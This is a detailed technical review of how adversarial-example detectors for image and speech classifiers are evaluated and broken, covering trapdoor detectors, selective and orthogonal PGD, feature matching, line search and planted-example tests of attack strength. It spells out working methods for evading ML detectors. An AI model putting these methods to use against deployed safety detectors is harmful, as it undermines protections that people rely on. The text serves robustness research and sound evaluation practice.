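Shan and colleagues deliberately added a weakness to a network and watched for attackers who used it, whereas most defenders try to remove weaknesses. For each label they wanted to protect, they chose a faint pattern, called a trapdoor, such as five small squares of random noise. They added the trapdoor to some training images and trained the network to output the protected label whenever it was present. This gives an attacker's gradient search an easy route to that label. The search should therefore end at images that produce activations inside the network similar to the trapdoor's, even if the images don't contain the visible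 pattern.

To recognise such images, the defender records a signature

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x[h(x+\Delta)],$$

where Δ is the pattern and $h$ gives the network's values just before the softmax. The detector rejects an input if the cosine similarity

$$\frac{h(x)\cdot S}{\|h(x)\|\,\|S\|}$$

is above a threshold. Shan and colleagues reported detection rates above 94% at a 5% false-positive rate, using six attacks on four sets of images.

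They also proved that an input resembling a trapdoored image inside the network is very likely to get the protected label. Following the trapdoor is therefore enough for an attack to succeed, but they acknowledged that the proof doesn't rule out successful attacks that avoid it. They argued that attackers would follow the trapdoor based on experiments with existing attacks, including some adapted to the detector.

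Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, looked for adversarial examples away from the trapdoor. He took 100 steps on a weighted sum of the classifier's cross-entropy and the similarity to the signature, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This reduced the area under the detector's ROC curve to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The attack worked with a weight of λ = 8, but λ = 5 was too small and λ = 10 too large. Shan and colleagues had tried the same objective without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when its objective is sensible.

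### Switching between the two goals

An attacker can avoid choosing a weight by working on one condition at a time. Carlini's improved attack checks before each step whether the classifier already mislabels the input. If it does, the step lowers the detector's score; otherwise, the step increases the classifier's loss.

Bryniarski and colleagues call this approach selective PGD. Their version is targeted and repeats

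$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(x' - \alpha\, d(x')\big), \qquad d(x') = \begin{cases} \nabla L(x') & \text{if } C(x') \neq t,\\ \nabla g(x') & \text{if } C(x') = t. \end{cases}$$

As before, α is the step size and Proj brings the image back within the budget. Once the classifier outputs the target class, the attack stops changing the image to fool the classifier and changes it to fool the detector instead. It no longer matters if one gradient is a thousand times longer than the other, because the attack never adds them together. Very different lengths may still need different step sizes.

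The disadvantage is that the two kinds of step may cancel out. A step against the detector can restore the correct label. The next step must then change the label again, which may raise the detector's score back to where it was.

### Removing the conflicting part of a step

Orthogonal PGD removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. In an image with two pixels, for example, the attacker might make the fastest progress against the classifier by moving in the direction (1, 0), and against the detector by moving in the direction (−2, 1). These are the two gradients, with signs chosen so that moving along them helps the attacker.

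The effect of a small step on each goal is the dot product of the step and that goal's gradient. Adding the two gradients gives the step (−1, 1), which gains 3 units against the detector but loses 1 against the classifier. If the image was only just misclassified, this step may restore the correct label.

To preserve progress against the classifier, the attacker splits the detector's gradient into (−2, 0), which lies along the classifier's gradient, and (0, 1), which is perpendicular to it. The attacker keeps only the second part. The step (0, 1) makes 1 unit of progress against the detector and, to first order (for steps small enough that the gradients stay the same), has no effect on the classifier.

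A weighted sum could help with both goals here. The step (1, 0) + λ(−2, 1) makes progress against the classifier only if λ is below 0.5, and against the detector only if λ is above 0.4. But if the detector's gradient doubles in length later in the search, λ must be between 0.2 and 0.25, so a weight of 0.45 no longer works. Bryniarski and colleagues warn that in the worst case no single weight works for the whole search.

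In general, orthogonal PGD replaces the direction $d(x')$ in selective PGD with

$$d(x') = \begin{cases} \nabla L - \dfrac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g & \text{if } C(x') \neq t,\\[2ex] \nabla g - \dfrac{\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2}\,\nabla L & \text{if } C(x') = t. \end{cases}$$

The first line moves the input towards the target class without changing the detector's score, and the second lowers the detector's score without changing the classifier's loss. Carlini's earlier attack projected only the steps against the classifier.

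Implementers should derive the method from the definition of a projection, because the formulas printed in both papers can be misleading. Carlini's formula divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths, so the result is exactly perpendicular only if the gradients are equally long or were already perpendicular. In the usual notation, Bryniarski and colleagues' formula subtracts a multiple of a gradient from itself, although their text describes the perpendicular step. Taking the sign of each pixel's value, as PGD often does for L-infinity budgets, can also make the step no longer perpendicular. For example, the step (1, −2) is perpendicular to the gradient (2, 1), but its signs, (1, −1), are not.

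The projection also has a drawback: it shortens the gradient. When the cosine between the gradients is −0.762, the median that Yun and colleagues measured, about 65% of the gradient's length remains. If the gradients are exactly opposite, nothing remains and the attack stops moving, whereas Selective PGD would still take a full step.

Switching and projection together reduced the original trapdoor detector's area under the ROC curve from 0.46 to 0.02. At a 10% false-positive rate, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. An area this close to zero means that adversarial examples almost always get lower suspicion scores than ordinary images. Reversing the detector's decisions wouldn't fix this, since an attacker would aim for high scores instead.

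The attack does not require the secret signature. Carlini noted that if ordinary attacks produce images that resemble the trapdoor, an attacker can estimate the signature by averaging the network's internal values on those images. He went from first looking at the code to the final attack in two and a half hours.

### Four detectors that fell in 2021

Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and more layers to their detector. Bryniarski and colleagues then attacked a version that leaves out a random selection of internal values when it computes the signature and the similarity. It was one of four published detectors in their study, none of which had previously been broken in the form they tested.

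In Dense Layer Analysis (DLA), Sperl and colleagues trained a second network to recognise adversarial examples from the values in the classifier's dense layers, where every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. They reported an accuracy of at least 73.9% for every attack they tried.

The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID), by Tian and colleagues, compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine detail. The designers expected the two classifiers to disagree more on adversarial examples, which they thought lie near sharply curved class boundaries. They reported an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.95 for every attack.

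The fourth detector, by Liu and colleagues, borrows from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Its SPAM features record how the difference between one pair of neighbouring pixels predicts the next difference. An adversarial change may disturb this pattern. The features depend on counting rounded differences, which is not differentiable, so Bryniarski and colleagues had to write a differentiable approximation before they could attack the detector.

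For each detector, the attacks targeted a random wrong class and counted as successful only if the classifier output that class and the detector accepted the image. The attacks on the SPAM detector used ImageNet, and the others used CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates for L-infinity budgets of 0.01 and 8/255 (about 0.031).

| Detector | Success in original tests, 0.01 | Selective PGD, 0.01 | Orthogonal PGD, 0.01 | Orthogonal PGD, 8/255 | Better of the two attacks, 0.01, at 50% false positives |
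|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 100% | 44.1% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 76.6% |
| SPAM | 3% | not run | 98.8% | 100% | 54% |

All columns except the last use a 5% false-positive rate for the new attacks. At a 50% rate, the detector rejects half of all ordinary images, far too many for practical use. Even then, the attacks succeeded about half the time or more in most cases.

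Neither attack was always better. Selective PGD was much stronger against DLA at the smaller perturbation budget. Orthogonal PGD was stronger against trapdoors at a 50% false-positive rate, where it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 50.5% for selective PGD. Orthogonal PGD may have done worse against DLA because the classifier's and detector's gradients were so nearly opposite that projection removed most of each step, but Bryniarski and colleagues did not test this.

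The evidence is strongest for trapdoors and DLA, because their designers confirmed that the adversarial examples worked. For SID, the attackers used the original code and trained models. For SPAM, they wrote their own version of the detector, replaced the original decision rule with a small neural network, and tested only the simpler of the two feature sets that Liu and colleagues had proposed. The result shows that the SPAM features don't reliably reveal adversarial examples, but it is weaker evidence about the complete original detector.

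The study also doesn't show how much the new objectives contributed, because it compares them with the attacks in the original papers, not with an equally carefully tuned weighted sum. Carlini's work on trapdoors makes a more direct comparison, but there the weighted sum had already made the detector useless.

### Later results with the same attacks

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) tested detectors with six network designs, trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes from ImageNet. Against ordinary PGD on the classifier, every detector had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. Against selective and orthogonal PGD, with a budget of 16/255, the area was close to 0 for most detectors. The main exception was a CIFAR-10 detector with an area of about 0.6.

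The researchers then trained the detectors further on examples from orthogonal PGD, generating new ones as each detector changed. After this training, neither attack succeeded more than 6% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. They presented the training as a way to make detectors robust to adaptive attacks.

Lapid and colleagues' result needs a stronger test, since they evaluated the new detectors only with ordinary PGD and the two attacks closest to the training method. The attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, with success rates of up to 17% at some budgets. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the true success rate can't fall, and a measured fall is one of the five warning signs of masked gradients. The attackers' loss also stopped improving after a few steps. Lapid and colleagues took this as a sign of resilience, but masked gradients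 can have the same effect.

Orthogonal PGD is not always the strongest attack. Against the detector that Yun and colleagues proposed, it left a robust accuracy of 33.7% at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. A weighted-sum attack reduced this to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight. The weighted-sum attack accepted any wrong label. If the orthogonal attack aimed for a particular wrong label, as in its original form, that harder goal may explain part of the gap.

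They tried three weights, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The largest weight gave the lowest accuracy, but its results varied by about 8 percentage points between runs, so there is no clear trend. Weights above 1 might have worked better. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method blindly, because a different detector may require a different objective.

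## Re-evaluating detectors that had already faced adaptive attacks

A detector can pass an adaptive test because the attack was badly designed. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no one who proposed a defence in 2017 ran such a test, but nearly everyone did by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences and substantially weakened all of them, using only techniques already known. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. Five of the thirteen defences can reject inputs as well as classify them.

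### A test based on noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that measures how an image's logits change when random noise is added. They expected noise to partly undo adversarial changes and move the logits back towards the true class.

Let $y$ be the label that the classifier gives $x$, and let $i$ be any other class. For random noise δ, the detector computes

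$$T_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_y\big) - \big(Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y\big)\Big],$$

which is the average amount by which class $i$ gains on class $y$ under noise. It then standardises the result, using the mean and standard deviation for that pair of classes on ordinary images. If any class exceeds its threshold, the detector rejects the input.

On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, this detector caught 99.1% of examples from oblivious PGD, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Roth and colleagues then tested it with an adaptive attack that used expectation over transformation (EOT). At each PGD step, they averaged the loss over 100 copies of the image, with the same kind of noise that the detector uses. The detector still caught 71.4% of these examples, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%. They also tried following the gradient through the statistical test,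 but this attack was less effective.

EOT is a standard response to randomness, but Tramèr and colleagues found that it dealt with only half of the statistic. The second pair of logits doesn't depend on the noise, so one can take it out of the average:

$$T_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

The term $s_1$ measures sensitivity to noise. It is large if class $i$ often overtakes class $y$ when the image is noisy. The term $s_2$ measures how far class $y$ leads without noise. It is large if the classifier is unusually confident.

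The table shows how different attacks might score, with invented numbers, for a detector that rejects any input with a score above 3.

| Input | Lead of $y$ without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Score ($s_1 + s_2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| C&W example close to the boundary | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| PGD example | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| PGD example with EOT | 40 | 34 | 6 |

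The C&W example has a small lead that the noise easily reverses. PGD keeps increasing the lead, so even a moderate loss under noise gives a high detection score. With EOT, the example loses a smaller share of its lead, but the attack still increases the network's confidence without limit. To evade the detector, an adversarial example must withstand noise about as well as an ordinary image, and the network must not classify it more confidently than it would an ordinary image.

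### Feature matching

Ordinary images already have both of these properties, so an attacker can copy one. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise, and 10% when it combined ten. Using ten sources weakened the detector because ordinary images had more chances to be wrongly flagged, so each threshold had to be looser to keep the false-positive rate the same.

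They then applied EOT to the new objective, so that the logits also matched under noise. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the false-positive rate. Roth's team was therefore right to use EOT, but combined it with an objective that rewarded excess confidence.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed a very similar attack. They computed the average logits of each class, once for ordinary images and once for noisy copies, instead of copying one image. Their attack moves the logits of $x'$ towards the first average and the logits of its noisy copies towards the second. On a different CIFAR-10 network, with the same budget, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these examples at a 5% false-positive rate. In the same experiments, it caught between 48.8% and 88.2% of examples from an attack that only added noise to the C&W loss, depending on the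 noise strength.

Matching logits is a form of feature matching, an attack that makes the model's internal values resemble those of an ordinary input from another class. Let $h(x)$ be the values at some layer, and suppose the classifier and the detector both depend on the input only through $h(x)$. If the adversarial input $x'$ and the ordinary input $x_t$ satisfy $h(x') = h(x_t)$, the classifier gives them the same label, and the detector accepts $x'$ if it accepts $x_t$. The attacker doesn't need to know which statistic the detector computes or be able to differentiate it.

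A system by Li and colleagues combines several networks and rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. It measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an input's class probabilities and the average for its predicted class. Tramèr's team first tried to minimise this divergence directly, which was slow and didn't work. On CIFAR-10, however, the system first passes every image through an ordinary image network and uses only the resulting features. The team then matched those features to the features of an image from another class, and this attack succeeded every time.

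An attacker must match a layer that comes before everything the detector reads. If the detector also reads the raw pixels, matching later layers may not be enough. An exact match may also be impossible within the perturbation budget. Earlier work found that matching another image's logits is hard on adversarially trained classifiers, so Tramèr's team thought the attack would probably fail against the noise test combined with such a classifier. They left open how well that combination would work.

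### Noise and distance to the boundary

An adversarial example can keep its wrong label under random noise if it lies far inside the region of the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues designed a detector to catch these examples as well in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019). The detector relies on two properties of ordinary images: random noise rarely changes their label, but a gradient attack can change it in a few steps.

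For the first property, the detector adds Gaussian noise to the input and measures the L1 change in the class probabilities. For the second, it runs its own attack on the input and counts the gradient steps needed to change the label, once to any other label and once to a particular one. It rejects the input if the change in probabilities or either step count is too large. An adversarial example close to the decision boundary should fail the noise test, and one far from it should fail the step test.

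Yu and colleagues measured this conflict on 1,000 ImageNet images. When they optimised adversarial examples to withstand noise, the examples began to pass the noise test after about 100 steps. At about the same point, changing their label began to take more steps than it did for ordinary images. They concluded that attackers face a fundamental trade-off between the two tests.

Their adaptive attack added up four losses, which encouraged the image to:

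- have the original image's probabilities, but with the true class and the target class swapped, which avoids excess confidence
- keep those probabilities under noise
- change its label after one gradient step towards a random other class
- change its label after one gradient step away from its current class

Against attacks of this kind, they reported a worst-case detection rate of 49% on ImageNet, at a false-positive rate of 20%.

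Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four losses at once. Only the first had an adjustable weight, and they suspected that it dominated the others. The published results were also odd, because PGD with a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on logits. These two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other.

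They found a likely explanation in the code. PGD with an L-infinity budget normally uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, but this version used the gradient itself. The gradient of cross-entropy can be as large as 1 when the classifier is unsure and as small as $10^{-5}$ when it is confident. With a step size of 0.01, a pixel with a gradient of 1 moves by 0.01 in one step, while a pixel with a gradient of $10^{-5}$ needs 100,000 steps to move as far, if its gradient stays the same. If the attack used only the sign, both pixels would move by 0.01 in one step.

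The detector's own step count had the same problem. It was supposed to measure distance to the boundary, but it also depended heavily on confidence. Yu's team said they had left out the sign on purpose, but Tramèr's team thought the detector would probably have been more effective with it.

### Searching along a line

The new attack did not combine any losses. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$, then searched the straight line between it and the original image:

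$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x.$$

At α = 0 the image is the original, and at α = 1 it is the adversarial example. Every image in between stays within the budget, because its change is α times the full change. The label changes at some value of α. Just above that value, noise can still restore the original label, and far above it, the image is too far from the boundary. The attack searches between these two regions for an image that passes both tests.

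They first tried 1,000 values of α for each image. The detector had to run its own attack for every value, so a single image took several minutes. The search also sometimes failed because the right α was below $10^{-4}$. They then switched to binary search, which tests the midpoint of the remaining interval and discards half of it. If the midpoint passes the noise test but is too far from the boundary, the search continues on the side nearer the original image. If it is close enough to the boundary but fails the noise test, the search continues on the side nearer $x'$. (Their printed instructions swap these two moves.) If it fails both tests, the attacker makes a new $x'$ and starts again.

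Suppose the detector accepts any α between 0.30 and 0.34. The search tries 0.5, which is too far from the boundary, then 0.25, which fails the noise test, then 0.375, which is too far again, and finally 0.3125, which passes.

The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both. The trade-off that Yu's team had measured held for the examples their optimiser produced, but other examples within the same budget avoided it. The step count left out the sign operation, so the result does not show how a corrected version would perform.

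### A separate detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, used one detector per class. The detector $h_k$ learns to accept ordinary images of class $k$ and to reject images of all other classes, even after an attacker has altered them to look like class $k$. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta), 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x), 1\big)\Big],$$

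where 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". The method is asymmetrical because it alters only the images from other classes, with PGD.

There are two ways to use these detectors. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative system has no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low.

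Yin and colleagues tested the integrated system with a function like Carlini and Wagner's $G$, which treats "adversarial" as an extra class. The search often got stuck, with the classifier switching between right and wrong labels while the detectors continued to reject the image. They therefore wrote a loss that, like selective PGD, works on one condition at a time. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the attack increases

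$$\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x'),$$

the highest score from any detector except the true class's. They reported that attackers needed a mean L2 distance of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the dropout detector.

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand their attacks too. The adaptive test was well motivated, and nothing in the design suggested masked gradients. But the loss could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. Suppose the classifier labels a 3 as a 7, and each detector accepts any image it scores above 0. The detector for 7 gives the image −2, and the detector for 8 gives it 1. The attack raises the higher score, perhaps from 1 to 5, but the system consults only the detector for 7, which still rejects the image.

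Yin's team used the same formula from the start for the generative system. An attack on this system can raise the score for 7 from 1 to 6 while the score for the true class, 3, rises from 4 to 9. The loss improves by 5, but the system still labels the input as 3.

### Multi-targeted attacks

To fix this, Tramèr's team chose a wrong class $t$ in advance and ran a targeted attack. For the integrated system, the attack first raises the target class's lead over the next-highest logit,

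$$Z(x')_t - \max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i,$$

until it reaches a small margin κ, so that the classifier outputs $t$. After that, the attack raises only $h_t(x')$, the score of the detector for $t$. For the generative system, they replaced the logits with the detectors' scores.

The target class in a single targeted attack may be hard to reach from a given image. A multi-targeted attack therefore tries every wrong class in turn and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10 this means nine attacks per image, each with 100 steps of PGD. Any successful adversarial example has one of these nine labels, so the nine attacks together don't exclude any possible example. Fixing the target in each attack also prevents the search from switching classes partway through.

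With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the robust accuracy of the integrated system fell from 30% to 11%. That of the generative system fell from 55% to 37%, which is less than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

Tramèr and colleagues thought the remaining robustness was probably real, though the evidence comes from attacks rather than a proof. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. When Yin's team let an attack change an image without limit to raise a detector's score, the image came to look recognisably like the detector's class, which is also typical of adversarially trained classifiers.

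The training method may explain part of the weakness. Each class's detector learns to reject altered images from other classes, but not to keep accepting altered images from its own. An attacker can therefore succeed against the generative system by lowering the true class's score. Tramèr's team suggested training all the detectors on altered versions of every image.

### A detector for speech recognition

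Yang and colleagues (2019) designed a detector for speech-to-text systems. It transcribes the whole recording, then transcribes only the first part and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcription. It counts how many letters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, and rejects the recording if the two differ too much.

For example, an attacker may alter a recording of "good morning everyone" so that the system transcribes it as "open the front door". If the first half alone is still transcribed as "good morni", the detector will flag the mismatch. Yang's team usually used the first half of the recording, but also tested a version that used a random share between 20% and 80%.

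One of their three adaptive attacks was almost what Tramèr and colleagues would have used. For a target phrase $t$, it minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2 + \lambda\Big(L\big(f(x'),t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\mathrm{pre}}),t_{\mathrm{pre}}\big)\Big),$$

where δ is the change to the recording, $f$ is the speech recogniser, and "pre" marks the first part of the recording or phrase. The attack often failed, although there was no limit on the size of the change. This is one of the five warning signs, and it pointed to an error in the test. Yang's team had not released the code for their attack, so Tramèr's team could not find the cause.

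They wrote their own version of the same attack. They considered it important to take the target for the first part of the recording from the phrase the attacker wants, not from the system's current transcription of the whole recording. That transcription is still wrong early in the search, so using it would make the two losses conflict. To evade the random version of the detector, they attacked the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at the same time. Once an attack succeeded, they tightened the limit on the change to the recording and continued.

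The new attack used essentially the same objective as the one that had failed, but it produced the target phrase and evaded the detector every time. The detector made the attack only slightly harder, raising the median L-infinity distance by 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 levels.

### Training a detector on adaptive attacks

A designer can respond to a successful attack by training the detector on examples from that attack. Hosseini and colleagues tried this with small networks that took as input the logits of an image and the average logits of its noisy copies. They trained one network on C&W examples and another on their own logit-matching examples. They then attacked the second network by adding its loss to the logit-matching loss. Finally, they trained a detector for 25 rounds, each time with 1,000 new examples made to evade its current version. The table shows detection rates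 at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Examples used in training | Logit-matching attack | Attack that also targets the trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 1.6% | not run |
| Logit matching | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| 25 rounds of new examples | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Training made the detector much better at recognising the logit-matching attack but left it almost useless against an attack aimed at its final version. Hosseini's team concluded that detectors cannot reliably identify adversarial examples from logits. Their evidence is too narrow to support that conclusion, because they tested only one small detector design and a classifier without adversarial training.

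In 2024, Lapid and colleagues gave their detectors further training with a method they call RADAR, which uses a similar loop but had very different results. The classifier stays fixed. For each batch of 32 ordinary images, orthogonal PGD makes 32 altered copies that aim to fool both the classifier and the current detector, and the detector then trains on all 64. After an initial phase with ordinary PGD examples, this loop runs for 20 passes through the training data. Each detector is a full image network that reads the pixels, so it has far more information than a network that reads only logits.

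At a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, Lapid's team reported a robust accuracy of 99.8% against orthogonal PGD. This is probably the share of attacks that failed. It can't be the share of images that a classifier labels correctly when unaltered and that also withstand attack, because none of the team's classifiers was more than 95% accurate on unaltered images. The team reported a lower figure, 99.2%, at the smaller budget of 0.01, which is another sign that the attacks missed some adversarial examples at 8/255.

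They also tested detectors trained with one classifier against attacks on another. The detectors usually worked, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.99. This shows that the detectors did not depend on one classifier, but the tests used the same attacks as before, orthogonal and selective PGD.

All the evidence in the paper comes from the designers' own attacks. An independent test should first try a smaller step size. The reported one is 0.03, almost half of the training budget of 16/255 (about 0.063), and steps that large may skip adversarial examples that smaller ones would find, both in training and in the final test. A tester could also run multi-targeted attacks and weighted sums, or use feature matching on the detector's inner layers.

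Adversarial training may help detectors, since the ones Yin's team trained kept part of their robustness under much better attacks. But the best of those systems ended with a robust accuracy of 37%. RADAR's figures are so much higher that masked gradients seem a more likely explanation than a detector that almost no attack can evade.

### Consistent losses and simple attacks

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One can check this by imagining a perfect optimiser. If the input it finds could still fail to fool the classifier or evade the detector, the loss is inconsistent, and more steps or better gradients will not fix it. Gradient masking is a different problem, in which the loss may describe the right goal but its gradients don't lead the attacker there.

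For a targeted attack on a classifier and a detector, let $m_C$ be the target class's lead over the next-highest logit, and let $m_D$ be the amount by which the detector's score is below its threshold. The attack succeeds if both are positive. Their sum is inconsistent. With $m_C = 10$ and $m_D = -2$, the sum is 8 but the detector rejects the input, while with $m_C = 1$ and $m_D = 1$ the sum is only 2 and the attack succeeds. The smaller of the two,

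$$\min(m_C, m_D),$$

is positive exactly when the attack succeeds. It may still be hard to optimise if the two goals conflict.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Tramèr's team attacked EMPIR, a classifier that takes a majority vote among three networks, by averaging the networks' probabilities. They knew the average did not quite match a majority vote, but the attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they did not need a better loss. An inconsistent loss matters mainly when an attack fails, because the failure is then weak evidence that the defence is robust.

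For the same reason, they start with an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and add to it only if it fails. In the speech attack, they suspected that the two losses needed separate weights, but they tried a single weight first, and it was enough. When an attack that sums four losses fails, the cause may be a badly chosen weight, a poor gradient approximation, a conflict between two of the losses, or a real strength of the detector. The search along a line has only one parameter to adjust, α. When it failed on some images, they tried more values of α and found that the steps had been too coarse.

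## Checking that a failed attack means something

A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If a critic stays within the budget and finds enough inputs that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts, the robustness claim is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the system on those inputs. If an attack finds none, the system may be robust or the attack may be too weak. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every stronger attack, but an evaluator can at least check whether the failed attack was capable of succeeding.

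Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defence, however, usually have to produce working adversarial examples before anyone accepts that the evaluation was flawed. Zimmermann's team think it should be enough to show that the original attack was too weak to support the claim of robustness.

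### Routine checks

An attack may have failed because it stopped too early. The evaluator should keep doubling the number of steps until the robust accuracy and the attack's loss stop changing. The step size also matters. For example, twenty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.02, which is less than a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031).

Restarts help with images on which the attack succeeds only from some starting points. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, then $r$ independent runs succeed at least once with probability

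$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

If each independent run of an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on an image, at least one run succeeds 40% of the time with ten runs and 92% of the time with fifty. Extra steps and restarts barely improved the attack by Tramèr's team on Yin's detectors, which suggests that it had nearly converged. But an attack can also converge to the wrong answer. For example, if the gradient is exactly zero, PGD gives the same result after 10 steps as after 10,000.

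The evaluator should next run the attack separately at several budgets and plot the success rate, which should never fall as the budget grows. Reusing successful examples from smaller budgets gives a better estimate of robustness, but it guarantees that the curve never falls, which hides one of the five warning signs of masked gradients.

An attack that can change each pixel to any valid value should succeed on every image. If it doesn't, the evaluator can start from an ordinary image of another class that the detector accepts, and gradually move it towards the original while the classifier still gives the wrong label and the detector still accepts the image. The starting image already counts as a success, which shows that the first attack failed because of its search method.

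Some gradient-free attacks use only the system's final decision, while others use its scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that both kinds can sometimes optimise a loss that is difficult to differentiate. When the system includes a detector, the attack must account for the detector's output as well as the classifier's. If a gradient-free attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is flawed.

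When combining attacks, the evaluator should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 out of 100 images and another succeeds on 30, with 10 images in common. Separately, the attacks suggest robust accuracies of 60% and 70%, but together they succeed on 60 images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. Within a single run, the evaluator should save any intermediate image that fools both the classifier and the detector, because later steps may undo that success. If the detector is random, a saved image may have passed by luck, so the evaluator should test it again with new random choices.

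Some of these checks can run automatically. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposed six measurements that reveal when a gradient attack's search has gone wrong, and a protocol for fixing the problems. The paper tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas, and identified two previously undescribed kinds of failure that affected many popular attack implementations.

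### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators from Pintor's team passively monitor an attack for signs of trouble as it runs. Zimmermann and colleagues developed an active test, in which they alter the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. They compare this to a unit test, which checks one part of a program on a case with a known answer.

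The basic version applies to a classifier whose last layer is linear, as in most neural networks. It keeps all the earlier layers, which turn an image $x$ into a list of values $h(x)$, and replaces the last layer with a new one that has only two possible outputs. The tester does the following for each image:

1. Draw many random points inside the perturbation budget, leaving a small gap below the limit. These are the inner points, and they include the original image.
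2. Draw at least one point at exactly the distance ε. This is the planted adversarial example.
3. Compute $h$ for all these points, and train a linear layer $w\cdot h(x)+c$ that is negative for every inner point and positive for the planted one.
4. Adjust $c$ so that the boundary between the two outputs lies very close to the planted point, which leaves only a small region for the attack to find.
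5. Run the original attack from the original image, and record whether it finds a point within the budget where the new layer's output is positive.

The planted point may look just like the original image and counts as adversarial only because the new classifier labels it differently. If no linear layer can separate the two sets of points, the tester skips that image. This happened for a few images with one defence.

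The earlier layers stay the same, so any rounding, random noise or masked gradients in them hinder the attack as they did in the original system. Zimmermann and colleagues also scaled the new layer's weights to match the original logit range, because some weak attacks fail when logits are very large or small.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann's team used 512 CIFAR-10 images and counted a score below 0.95 as failing the test. Each image usually had 999 random inner points and one planted point. They put the planted point at a corner of the L-infinity budget, where every pixel changes by the full ε, which made it harder to find.

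The tester also needs to know how hard the test is. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried 400 random points for each image and recorded how often at least one succeeded. If random search succeeds about as often as the attack, the attack's score means little.

### Regular and inverted tests for detectors

If a system has a detector, the attack must find a point that the new classifier labels as positive and the detector accepts. The regular test guarantees that such a point exists by redrawing the planted point until the detector accepts it. The test does not change the detector.

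Feature matching also needs an input from another class to imitate, and the detector must accept that input. To find candidates, the tester draws points outside the budget, at a distance of 1.75ε in the experiments, and keeps only those the detector accepts. The new classifier learns to give these points the same label as the planted point.

An attack can pass the regular test without evading the detector, because the detector was designed for a different classification problem and may reject almost nothing in this one. If it accepts 95% of the points that the new classifier labels as positive, an attack that ignores the detector could score about 0.95.

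The inverted test reverses the detector's decisions. The planted point is now one that the original detector rejects, and the attack has to find a positive point that the original detector rejects. In the example, an attack that ignores the detector would score only about 0.05. To pass both tests, an attack has to search for points that the original detector accepts in one test and rejects in the other.

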